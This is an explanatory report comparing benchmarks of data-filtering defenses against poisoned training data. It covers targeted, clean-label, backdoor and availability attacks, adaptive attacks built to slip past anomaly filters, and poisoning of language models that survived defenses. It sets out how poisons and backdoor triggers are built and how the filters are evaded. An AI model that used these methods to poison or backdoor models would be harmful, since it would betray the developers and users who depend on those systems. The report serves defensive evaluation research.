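# Benchmark comparisons of data-filtering defenses against poisoned training data

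## Poisoned training data, filters, and how a filter is scored

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Each added or altered item is a poisoned example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

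Large training sets make the attack easier because developers scrape much of their data from the web, and nobody can check it all by hand. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, cite Open Images, with about 9 million scraped items, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million. A filtering defense, or filter, scores training examples for suspicion and removes the most suspicious ones. How well this protects a model depends heavily on the attacker's goal.

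### What the attacker wants

Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one test input that the attacker picks but does not alter. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tried this with photos of dogs and fish. They took a network that already recognised everyday objects and retrained only its last layer, using 900 photos of each animal plus a single poisoned photo. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test photo as the target, and the network always misclassified the target. Overall test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2%, from 99.5%.

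Those poisons were also clean-label, meaning that a person would agree with the label each one carried. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photos in ten classes), Shafahi and colleagues altered photos of frogs, left the label "frog" on them, and tried to make a network take one particular airplane for a frog. To make such a poison, the attacker searches for an image x that minimises

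‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target (the airplane), b is the ordinary frog photo the attacker starts from, and f turns an image into its features, the list of numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. The first term pulls the poison towards the airplane in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the frog, and β sets how close. When the network trains on the poison, it has to put that point on the frog side of its decision boundary, and the nearby airplane may end up there too.

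Clean-label poisons need checking case by case, because the altered image may no longer match its label. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created this attack without a hard limit on how much the pixels could change, and one of their poisoned cat photos was no longer recognisable as a cat.

In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves whenever an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on photos of stop signs and labelled those photos as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign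 with 95% confidence. Their attacker also controlled the training, so a defender would have no chance to filter the data. However, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe other work that planted backdoors by tampering with only the data, using far fewer poisoned examples.

Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, lowers the model's accuracy on all ordinary inputs. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint to see to every training photo in CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 94.77% test accuracy when trained on the original photos and 19.93% when trained on the altered ones, where random guessing would give 10%. They designed the noise to bring the network's training error on each photo close to zero, so that the network has nothing left to learn from the photo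 itself. They wanted people to be able to treat their own pictures this way before posting them, to keep companies from training on them. The damage to the model is the same whatever the purpose, and removing suspicious photos cannot leave a clean training set because every photo has been altered.

NIST notes that availability attacks show up in routine accuracy checks. But targeted and backdoor attacks barely change accuracy, so a developer who checks only test accuracy has no reason to look for them.

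### How a filter works

A filter gives every training example a suspicion score and removes those that score above a threshold, and the developer trains on the rest. NIST calls this training data sanitization. The assumption is that poisoned examples differ from clean ones. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sanitization from defenses that change the training procedure and from those that inspect or repair the finished model.

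Many filters need a trained network to score examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) describes a typical procedure, in which the developer trains a network on the suspect data, extracts its features for every example in a class, scores the examples, removes those with the highest scores and trains again. This requires two training runs, and the network used for scoring has also learned from the poisoned examples. For backdoors this is partly an advantage, because a network that has learned the trigger will represent triggered images differently from clean ones.

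The scores fall into several families. The simplest is an example's distance from the centre of its class, which is the average of all examples with the same label. Goldblum and colleagues describe a two-class version that measures this distance either directly or along the line joining the two centres.

A neighbour-based score measures how well an example's label matches the labels of the examples closest to it. This suits the clean-label attack above, where a photo labelled "frog" has the features of an airplane. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports catching nearly all the poisons from two such attacks while discarding a small percentage of clean images, provided the defender chooses a suitable number of neighbours.

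Filters based on training loss remove the examples on which the model's error is highest, because mislabelled examples are hard to fit. NIST lists a similar technique, the trimmed loss function, among methods that make training itself more robust. But the noise that Huang and colleagues designed lowers the model's error on poisoned photos, so a filter that discards high-loss examples would tend to keep them.

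Spectral Signatures looks for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. If all the backdoored images in a class share a trigger, their features have something in common, and the cloud of points stretches that way. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) writes the score of example j as

s = (h − h̄) · v

where h is the example's feature vector, h̄ the average over the class, and v the direction of greatest variation. The 2018 paper also gives a condition for this to work. Call the poisoned share of the data ε, and let it be below one half. There must then be a cut-off such that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples score above it in size, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones score below it. Take a class of 5,000 images with 500 poisoned, so that ε is 10%. A filter using that cut-off would catch more than 450 of the poisons, and could still throw out nearly 450 clean images along with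 them.

Activation Clustering uses k-means to split the features of each class into two groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that the groups should differ because a clean image gets its label from features of that class, while a backdoored image gets the same label from features of another class plus the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups for any class, poisoned or not. The defender therefore needs another rule to decide whether a class is poisoned, such as a measure of how cleanly the two groups separate. With a subtle trigger, they may hardly separate, and the overview gives the example of a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10.

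Gradient-based filters score each training example by its gradient, which determines how the example changes the model's weights at a training step, and treat unusual gradients as suspicious. Goldblum and colleagues summarise the guarantee behind these methods as being that if a single example has a large effect on the model, the method will identify it as an outlier. This guarantee doesn't cover many poisoned examples that each have a small effect.

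An attacker who knows any of these scores can design an attack to try to evade it, which is called an adaptive attack.

### Detection and outcome

An evaluator can score a filter by what it removed or by what the model does afterwards.

Detection measures compare the examples a filter removes with the examples that are actually poisoned, which evaluators know because they planted the poison. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. The removal fraction is the share of the training set that it removes.

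Outcome measures require training again on the data left after filtering. The attack success rate is how often the attacker achieves their goal on the retrained model, and clean accuracy is that model's accuracy on unaltered test data.

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and a filter removes 5,000 images, 400 of which are poisoned.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
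| Poisoned | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Clean | 4,600 | 44,900 | 49,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

The true positive rate is 400 out of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is 4,600 out of 49,500, or 9.3%. The removal fraction is 5,000 out of 50,000, or 10%. Only 8% of the removed images were poisoned, so the filter removed 11.5 clean images for each poisoned one. That is still far better than chance, since removing 5,000 images at random would catch about 50 poisoned ones.

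These figures aren't enough to tell whether the model is safe. Filtering has cut the poisoned share from 1% to 0.22%, but 100 poisoned images remain, and whether that is enough for an attack to succeed depends on the attack. In the dog and fish experiment, one was enough. When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a network on CIFAR-10, attacks using about 50 poisoned images each had success rates of up to 60%.

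*PiDAn* (2022) tested Spectral Signatures with a removal fraction of 15%, the setting originally recommended for that method. The filter found fewer than half of the poisoned images in a large ImageNet dataset and fewer than 30% in a traffic-sign dataset, and the attack success rate stayed high after retraining. The paper proposes a competing method, which creates an incentive to show the older one at a disadvantage, but the result shows that removing 15% of the data can leave a backdoor working.

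A low attack success rate after filtering means little unless the same attack often succeeded without the filter, so a benchmark has to report results for both the defended and undefended models. Clean accuracy needs the same comparison, because losing the 4,600 clean images in the example shrinks the training set and may remove the unusual images most useful for training.

The attack success rate also measures different things for different attacks. In a backdoor study, it is usually the share of triggered test inputs that one trained model gets wrong. In targeted poisoning, each trial has one target and one trained model, and the rate is the share of trials in which the attack works. A rate of 60% therefore means that one model fails on 60% of triggered inputs in the first case, and that 60% of separate attacks succeed in the second. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as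 We Think?* (2025) adds that an average over targets doesn't show how much harder some test images are to flip than others.

### How the victim trains

Three training settings recur in the literature. In from-scratch training, the developer starts with random weights and trains all of them on the suspect data. In transfer learning, the developer freezes a pre-trained network and trains only a new last layer. In fine-tuning, the developer starts with a pre-trained network and continues to train all of it. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" for training that starts from pre-trained weights, which counts as fine-tuning here.

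How a poison acts depends on how the network is trained. With the features frozen, the dog and fish network could fit its poison only by moving the decision boundary, which turned by 23 degrees on average and put the target in the wrong class. The last layer also had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training photos, so it was bound to fit the poisoned one. Under fine-tuning, the boundary barely moved. The network adjusted its earlier layers until the poisoned frog was again grouped with the other frogs, away from the airplane. One poison was therefore no longer enough, and the researchers used about 50, each with a faint overlay of the target image. Training from scratch is even harder to attack with clean labels, because there are no fixed features to aim at. *MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first success in this setting.

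A filter can also miss poison that entered at an earlier stage of training. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for US signs, replaced its last three layers and trained those on clean photos of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A filter run over the Swedish photos would have had no poison to find. Goldblum and colleagues report that fine-tuning the whole network on clean data removes a basic backdoor of this kind almost entirely.

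### Poison budgets

The poison budget is how much the attacker may change. Most papers state it as a share of the training set, but the share alone does not determine how hard the attack is. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set. They found no consistent trend, and attacks that looked stronger at one size looked weaker at another. A budget therefore also needs to include the number of poisoned examples. Their benchmark allows 25 poisons among 2,500 images for transfer learning on CIFAR-10, and 500 among the full 50,000 for training from scratch. Both budgets are 1%, but the attacker in the from-scratch setting has twenty times as many images to work with.

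For attacks that alter existing images, a third number limits how much each image may change. In that benchmark, no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the same limit that Huang and colleagues applied to their noise. A looser limit gives the attacker more power but visibly damages the images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the limit of 8 to four published attacks, all four became less effective.

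The budget also affects how well the filter works. NIST notes that sanitization does better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks, so an attacker who uses fewer poisons gives up some of the attack's effect to be harder to detect. For a filter that works class by class, the relevant figure is the poisons' share of their class. If all 500 poisons in a set of 50,000 images carry the same label, and each of the ten classes holds 5,000 images, the poisons make up 1% of the data but 10% of their class.

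## Five anomaly detectors tested on linear classifiers

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters against availability poisoning. Existing attacks did limited damage, so they designed new ones to evade the filters. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film review sentiment dataset.

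### The setting

The model was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. For an email, the features are word counts. Training aims to find weights that put every example's total on the correct side of zero by at least a set margin. An example that misses the margin adds to the loss in proportion to the shortfall.

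The attacker sees the clean training set and adds poisoned examples, up to 3% of its size. The defender fits a filter to the mixture, removes the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. On Enron, about 124 of the 4,261 emails are poisoned and the filter removes about 213, so it fails only if it scores the wrong emails highest.

| Filter | Score of an example x with label y | What it removes |
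|---|---|---|
| L2 | ‖x − μ_y‖ | Examples far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y) | Examples far from their centre along the line joining the two centres |
| Loss | max(0, 1 − y θ·x) | Examples that an SVM trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | Examples that the main directions of the data describe badly |
| k-NN | distance from x to its 5th nearest neighbour | Examples that lie far from any others |

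Here μ_y is the centre of class y, and θ holds the weights of an SVM trained on the unfiltered mixture. V holds the main directions of the data. The defender finds these by singular-value decomposition (SVD) and keeps just enough of them to leave 5% of the variation unexplained. The k-NN filter measures only distance and, unlike the neighbour-based filters for clean-label image poisons, does not compare labels.

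The L2 and slab filters come from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), which calls the L2 filter the "sphere defense".

Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it raised test error under all five. The error they report for an attack is therefore the lowest of the five test errors. The attacker has to make poison that passes every filter, which is harder than passing a single filter known in advance.

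### What the attacks achieved

Three older attacks serve as the baseline, all tested on Enron with 3% poison. Adding real examples with flipped labels raised test error by about 2 points, even though Koh and colleagues let the attacker take the examples from the test set and used only the L2 filter. A popular gradient-based attack did not raise test error above 10%. An earlier attack by the same three researchers reached 10.0% against the loss filter, even with some of their new improvements added. An error of 10% is still more than three times the clean error, so the filters reduced the damage from these attacks but did not eliminate it.

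In the new adaptive attacks, the attacker uses optimisation to search for the most harmful poison that the filters would accept.

The influence attack moves the poisoned points step by step in the direction that most increases the model's test loss, pulling them back into the accepted region after each step. The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions in optimisation, starts with a decoy model, a set of weights that does badly on test data but fits the clean training data fairly well. It then solves for poisoned points that make training end near the decoy. The min-max attack repeatedly adds the point that the current model fits worst among the accepted points that the decoy fits well.

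| | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence attack | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT attack | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max attack | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack did better when it recalculated the accepted region as the poison moved. The paper gives the resulting error as 21% in one place and 23% in another. With only 1% poison, error on Enron rose from 3% to 13%. The min-max attack also works with more than two classes, and it raised test error from 7.5% to 13.7% on the ten-digit version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

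Some filters helped much more than others. Koh and colleagues call the L2 filter essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset. The loss filter did the same on Enron, where word counts must be whole numbers and rounding sometimes left a poisoned point with a high loss. The k-NN and SVD filters added almost nothing.

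### Why the poison looked normal

Small groups of poisons that lie close together can evade the k-NN, SVD and loss filters. Each poison has near neighbours, so its k-NN score is low. The group also pulls the main directions of the data towards itself, which lowers its SVD score. The SVM is more likely to fit the poisons because fitting one fits them all, so their loss scores fall too. Anomaly detectors work well on errors that arise independently, such as faulty measurements, but an attacker can coordinate the poisons.

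Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker on a linear SVM can do as much with copies of two distinct points, one per class, as with any larger set of poisons, if the filter's accepted region is convex. Convex means that any point between two accepted points is also accepted, which is true of the L2, slab, loss and SVD filters. The poisons affect the trained weights only through the sum of their gradients, and the gradient of each poison that affects the weights is proportional to its features. Such poisons with the same label therefore have the same effect as copies of their average, which also passes a convex filter. The proof treats the accepted region as fixed, though in practice it shifts a little as the poison changes. A defender could delete exact repeats, but an attacker could get around this by making slight random changes to each copy.

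Bunching the poison does not help against the L2 and slab filters, because 3% poison barely moves the centre of a class. The attacker can therefore work out the accepted region from the clean data alone and keep the poison inside it. On Enron, attacks that did this raised error by only a few points less than attacks that kept updating the region. Far more poison does move the centres. At 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, the influence attack raised error by 7.5 points when it updated the region and by 1.1 points when it didn't.

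High loss is an unreliable sign of poison because the model used to measure the loss was also trained on the poison. If the attack works, that model fits the poisoned points well and some clean points badly. The older min-max attack failed against the loss filter because it used no decoy and chose points with high loss. The model kept fitting the clean data, so the poisoned points still had high loss. Once Koh and colleagues required the poison to have low loss under the decoy, the filter lost most of its effect.

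Poisoning 3% of the data can add 20 points of error because an SVM minimises a substitute loss that has no upper limit, so a few well-placed points can outweigh many ordinary ones. If a defender could directly minimise the share of examples the model gets wrong, an attacker who controls a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, or about 3.1 points for ε = 3%, but that kind of training is computationally hard. Koh and colleagues suggest a substitute loss with an upper limit as one possible defense, though it would make training harder and might let the attacker steer training into a bad solution.

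### Why more regularization can hurt

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the training loss. This limits the effect of any one example, so it might defend against poisoning. Koh and colleagues tested this on Enron by varying the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9 while the attacker assumed 0.09.

With the L2 filter as the defense, test error generally rose as the regularization strength λ increased. Stronger regularization keeps the SVM's weights small, so it cannot fit both the clean data and the poison well, and its accuracy on clean data suffers. If the attacks had worked by making the model overfit, more regularization should have weakened them. Reducing regularization did help against the influence attack, which caused less than 10% error at the lowest λ, but the min-max attack still caused 22% error there.

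The advice to use less regularization does not always hold for the loss filter. A higher λ sometimes made the filter more effective because it moved the defender's model away from the one the attacker had planned for, which gave a high loss to some poisons that would otherwise have passed.

### Datasets that held up

Poisoning did much less damage on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish than on the two text datasets. Dogfish consists of 1,800 photos of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network, so training an SVM on it amounts to transfer learning. The influence attack raised error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7.

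Steinhardt and colleagues had predicted this pattern in their 2017 paper. They calculated an upper bound on the test loss that any attacker could cause under the L2 and slab filters. The bound guaranteed good protection for MNIST-1-7 and, to a lesser extent, Dogfish when the share of poison was small. It gave no useful guarantee for Enron or IMDB.

However, the filters deserve only part of the credit for limiting the damage. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the same three attacks and a fourth on linear SVMs without a filter, again with 3% poison. Test error rose by less than 4 points on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish and more than 30 on Enron. With filters, Koh and colleagues had measured rises of roughly 0, 7 and 21 points. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed somewhat, and Suya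 and colleagues object that the earlier evaluation generated some invalid poisoned points. Still, it suggests that filtering removed perhaps a third of the damage on Enron and little of it on Dogfish. On MNIST-1-7, the protection came mostly from the dataset, so a benchmark that used only that dataset would have overstated the filters' effect.

Suya and colleagues attribute the difference to three properties. A dataset is harder to poison when its classes lie far apart, when each class varies little, and when the region where poison may lie is small. A filter can change only the size of that region. Low clean error does not reliably indicate that a dataset is hard to poison, because Enron remained just as vulnerable after the researchers removed the 3% of its emails closest to the decision boundary.

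Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, add a limit that depends on the decoy. They work it out for logistic regression, another linear classifier. For training to end at the decoy's weights w, the pull of the poison must cancel the pull of the clean data:

w·g + ε (w·p) = 0

Here g and p are the average loss gradients at w on the clean data and on the poison, and ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. The logistic loss keeps w·p above about −0.28 wherever the poison lies, so the attacker needs ε to be at least (w·g)/0.28. If w·g is 0.014, the minimum is 5%, and an attacker with a 3% budget cannot produce that decoy. A filter restricts where poison can lie, so it can raise this minimum but not lower it.

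### How much the attacker should know

Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean training set, the test set and the defender's training procedure, including the value of λ. The attacks rely heavily on all of this information. For example, the decoys come from training on mislabelled copies of test examples.

The researchers concede that a real attacker might lack some of this information. They defend the assumption by appealing to security by design, the principle that a defense should withstand an attacker who knows how it works. They also note that an attacker who wants particular errors, such as getting one website's fake stories classified as real, chooses the test examples and so knows them in advance.

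The point about chosen test examples fits targeted attacks better than the paper's experiments, which all aimed to raise error on ordinary data. A spammer might well collect emails similar to the test set but is unlikely to have the test set itself, and building and scoring an attack on the same examples can overstate its effect. The principle of security by design is more persuasive. A filter that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand weaker ones, though a filter that fails this test may still be useful against the attackers it is used against in practice.

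Some experiments weakened the attacker. In one, the defender trained with a single quick pass over the data, and in another the defender used the logistic loss while the attacker had planned for the SVM's loss. The attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which now cut the damage considerably. Its scores depend on the exact model the defender trains, so an attacker who guesses the model wrong is more likely to fail. The attacker had access to the data in every experiment. This was typical of the field, and *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lists published indiscriminate attacks that assume the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training algorithm.

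### Neural networks and later tests

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested poisoning attacks on neural networks with an attacker who knows the training data, model and training procedure but not the test set. The min-max attack that Koh and colleagues had improved was much weaker on neural networks. With 3% poison on the full ten-digit MNIST, it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.79 percentage points, of a three-layer network by 0.22, and of a small convolutional network (a type designed for images) by 0.06. The attack relies on a convex loss, for which training always finds the same best solution, and the losses of neural networks are not convex.

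The researchers' own attack matched it on logistic regression and did more damage to the networks. They then tested their attack against filters that each removed 3% of the training data. The influence filter removes the examples with the largest estimated effect on the trained model. Sever, which Koh and colleagues had named as a promising defense that someone should attack, scores gradients much as Spectral Signatures scores features.

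| Accuracy lost on MNIST (points) | No filter | Loss filter | Influence filter | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

The loss filter barely helped the networks, and Sever, the best of the three, recovered about 12% of the lost accuracy. But there was little to recover, because the attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by only 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%, much less than the drop for linear models on Enron. The researchers also did not design the attack to evade Sever, and they suggest that a version designed to do so might defeat it.

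The tests also included an attacker who does not know which model the defender will train. Poison made for logistic regression reduced the three-layer network's performance by only 0.12 points. Poison made for the convolutional network hurt all three models and reduced logistic regression's performance by 3.22 points, more than poison made for logistic regression did. Keeping the model secret is therefore weak protection if the attacker picks a good substitute model.

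*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes targeted poisoning of malware detectors, and its filters also remove the 5% most suspicious examples in each class. Average attack success rates were between 82% and 87% with defenses in place. The poisons were working program files with features close to those of normal training files, so outlier filters had little to detect. For language models, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned data that survived 11 data-level defenses, even when the defender knew how the data had been poisoned.

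*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites Koh and colleagues for the claim that most training-time defenses are largely ineffective against clean-label poison and stealthy backdoors. The 2018 experiments support a narrower claim, that poison can evade automatic outlier detectors. They involved no backdoors, and a person might well have noticed the wrong labels.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) responds to the demand that designers test their filters against adaptive attacks. Its filter, built for text-summarization models, looks for training examples with unusual influence on the model. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the filter caught 90.4% of the poisoned examples. When the attacker spread those examples evenly across the range of influence scores, it caught 73.8%. A separate check on the finished models still flagged every poisoned one, but narrowly, with a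 score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5. The designers of the defense also devised these attacks, and an outside attacker might find a better one.

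## A standard test for image-poisoning attacks

To judge a filter, one must know how often the attack works without it. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark tests only attacks. It measures how often published attacks on image classifiers succeed against an undefended network, and how much that rate depends on the test conditions.

### Four attacks under their original conditions

The researchers first re-created the tests in four earlier papers. In each, the attacker wants a network to put a target image in a chosen class, and makes poisons by altering photos from that class without changing their labels.

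Feature Collision is the frog-and-airplane attack of Shafahi and colleagues, which gives each poison nearly the same features as the target. Convex Polytope surrounds the target instead. The attacker looks for poisons x₁ to x_J whose features average out to the target's:

f(t) ≈ c₁f(x₁) + … + c_J f(x_J), where no c is negative and they add up to 1

If a linear last layer puts all the poisons in the attacker's class, it must also put any average of their features there. The target's features are such an average, so the target ends up in that class.

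The remaining two attacks are backdoors with a small square patch as the trigger. In Clean-Label Backdoor, the attacker alters each photo to make it hard for a network to classify, then pastes on the patch, which becomes the easiest thing to learn. In Hidden Trigger Backdoor, the attacker gives the poisons the features of a patched photo from the target's class, but shows the patch itself only at test time.

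| Attack | Network attacked | Training | Poisons | Pixel limit (out of 255) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | AlexNet variant | Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | 50 | None | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | ResNet-18 | Transfer learning on 500 CIFAR-10 images | 5 | 25.5 | 88% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | Narrow ResNet | From scratch on CIFAR-10 | 500 | 16 | 86% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Another AlexNet variant | Transfer learning on CIFAR-10 | 800 | 16 | 69% |

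Each success rate is an average over 100 trials with random targets and classes. The original papers used 30 trials for Feature Collision, 50 for Convex Polytope and 10 for Hidden Trigger Backdoor on CIFAR-10.

These baselines can't be used to rank the attacks, because the tests differ in almost every way. The Convex Polytope paper had compared its attack with Feature Collision, but Convex Polytope had a hard limit on pixel changes, while Feature Collision had only a penalty for large ones.

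### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then altered one part of each baseline and ran the attack again.

| Success rate (%) | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation and normalization, Adam optimizer | 42 | 37 | | |
| Augmentation and normalization, SGD optimizer | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
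| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel limit of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Most developers routinely augment their training photos by randomly flipping and cropping them, but none of the baselines included this step. On networks trained with SGD, adding augmentation and normalization (rescaling the colour values) cut the success rate of Feature Collision to 51% and that of Clean-Label Backdoor to 1%. The paper gives two figures for Convex Polytope, 19% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. The appendix also lists a drop of 76 points from the baseline of 88%, which matches the 12% figure.

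SGD and Adam are optimizers, procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. The original Feature Collision and Convex Polytope experiments used only Adam, and Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their results support this for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% under Adam to 12% under SGD, but Feature Collision's rose from 42% to 51%. Feature Collision's overall decline is therefore due entirely to augmentation and normalization.

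The choice of network mattered most for Feature Collision, whose success rate dropped from 92% to 4% on a ResNet-18. The AlexNet variant in its baseline classified only 74% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95% for a ResNet-18 trained with augmentation, so few developers would deploy it. Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate dropped only 6 points when the victim network changed, and Convex Polytope already used a ResNet-18.

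The pixel limit of 8 also greatly weakened Feature Collision, since that attack had no hard limit before. Convex Polytope lost only 8 points even though its limit shrank by two thirds.

Three of the baselines are also unusual because they pre-train the network on clean CIFAR-10 photos and then train it again on the same photos with poisons mixed in, whereas ordinary transfer learning uses a new dataset for the second stage. The attacker can therefore tamper only with the data used in the last few passes. When the researchers pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 other classes, the success rate fell to 16% for Feature Collision and 25% for Hidden Trigger Backdoor, but Convex Polytope succeeded every time.

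Black-box attackers, unlike white-box attackers, don't know the victim's network. They did badly with every attack except Clean-Label Backdoor, whose baseline was already a black-box test.

The original papers on Feature Collision and Convex Polytope mostly used one pair of classes each, but those pairs were not easier to attack than random ones. Feature Collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair (getting an airplane classified as a frog) and 92% of the time on random pairs. Convex Polytope succeeded 83% of the time on its original pair and 88% on random pairs, a gap that chance could explain with 100 trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the effect of class pairs as dramatic, which is too strong for these numbers.

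They also mirrored the target image after making the poisons. Feature Collision then worked 7% of the time and Convex Polytope 40%. Someone trying to hide a particular car from a camera would have to deal with photos that differ much more than mirror images do.

The success of backdoor attacks depended on the patch. Hidden Trigger Backdoor succeeded 20% of the time with a patch 3 pixels wide, 33% with 5 pixels and 69% with 8. Clean-Label Backdoor worked at any patch size, but replacing its patch with a resized copy of Hidden Trigger Backdoor's reduced its success rate from 86% to 2%.

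Most of these changes made the tests more realistic and the attacks weaker. Realistic tests are better for judging how much a developer should worry, but testing a filter requires an attack that works. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which proposes a defense that changes the training procedure, makes this argument about re-training a network on its pre-training data. This setup is easier to attack because the network's features already suit the task, so the paper advises against using it as the only test of an attack but considers it a suitable worst case for a defense.

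### The same 1% in training sets of different sizes

In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1%, increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, and left everything else as in each attack's baseline.

| Poisons / training images | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
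| 25 / 2,500 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

In tests with 500 images, Convex Polytope appears very effective, while Clean-Label Backdoor appears to have little effect. With 50,000 images, Clean-Label Backdoor is the strongest of the four attacks and Convex Polytope is the weakest. A filter's apparent strength would also depend on the number of images in the test.

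The pattern changed again when they ran all four attacks in the same transfer-learning setup, which later became their standard. Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25, then fell to 2% with 250. Feature Collision's varied between 2% and 23%, and neither backdoor attack exceeded 10%. Three of the four attacks did best with 25 poisons among 2,500 images, and Feature Collision came within a point of its best there. The standard test uses those same numbers, so it is fairly favorable to the attacks.

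A separate experiment kept the 2,500 images and added more poisons. Feature Collision's success rate rose from 22% with 25 poisons to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250, when every photo in the poisoned class was a poison. Convex Polytope reached 49%, and the backdoor attacks' success rates barely changed. The researchers describe the gains from adding poisons as almost always small, but the gain for Feature Collision was large.

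They chose 25 poisons partly to limit the computing needed to run the benchmark. They also searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted where the first 100 results came from. For each class, the largest source supplied between 5 images (frog) and 14 (dog). The 25 poisons make up 10% of the 250 photos in their class, so an attacker would need to supply about as large a share as one leading website does.

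### The protocol

The standard test fixes the conditions that had varied between papers. It uses a stored seed to pick the target images and the photos to be altered at random, so every attack gets the same 100 draws. Attacks may change each pixel by at most 8, and backdoor attacks may use any patch 5 pixels wide. The victim trains with SGD, normalization and augmentation.

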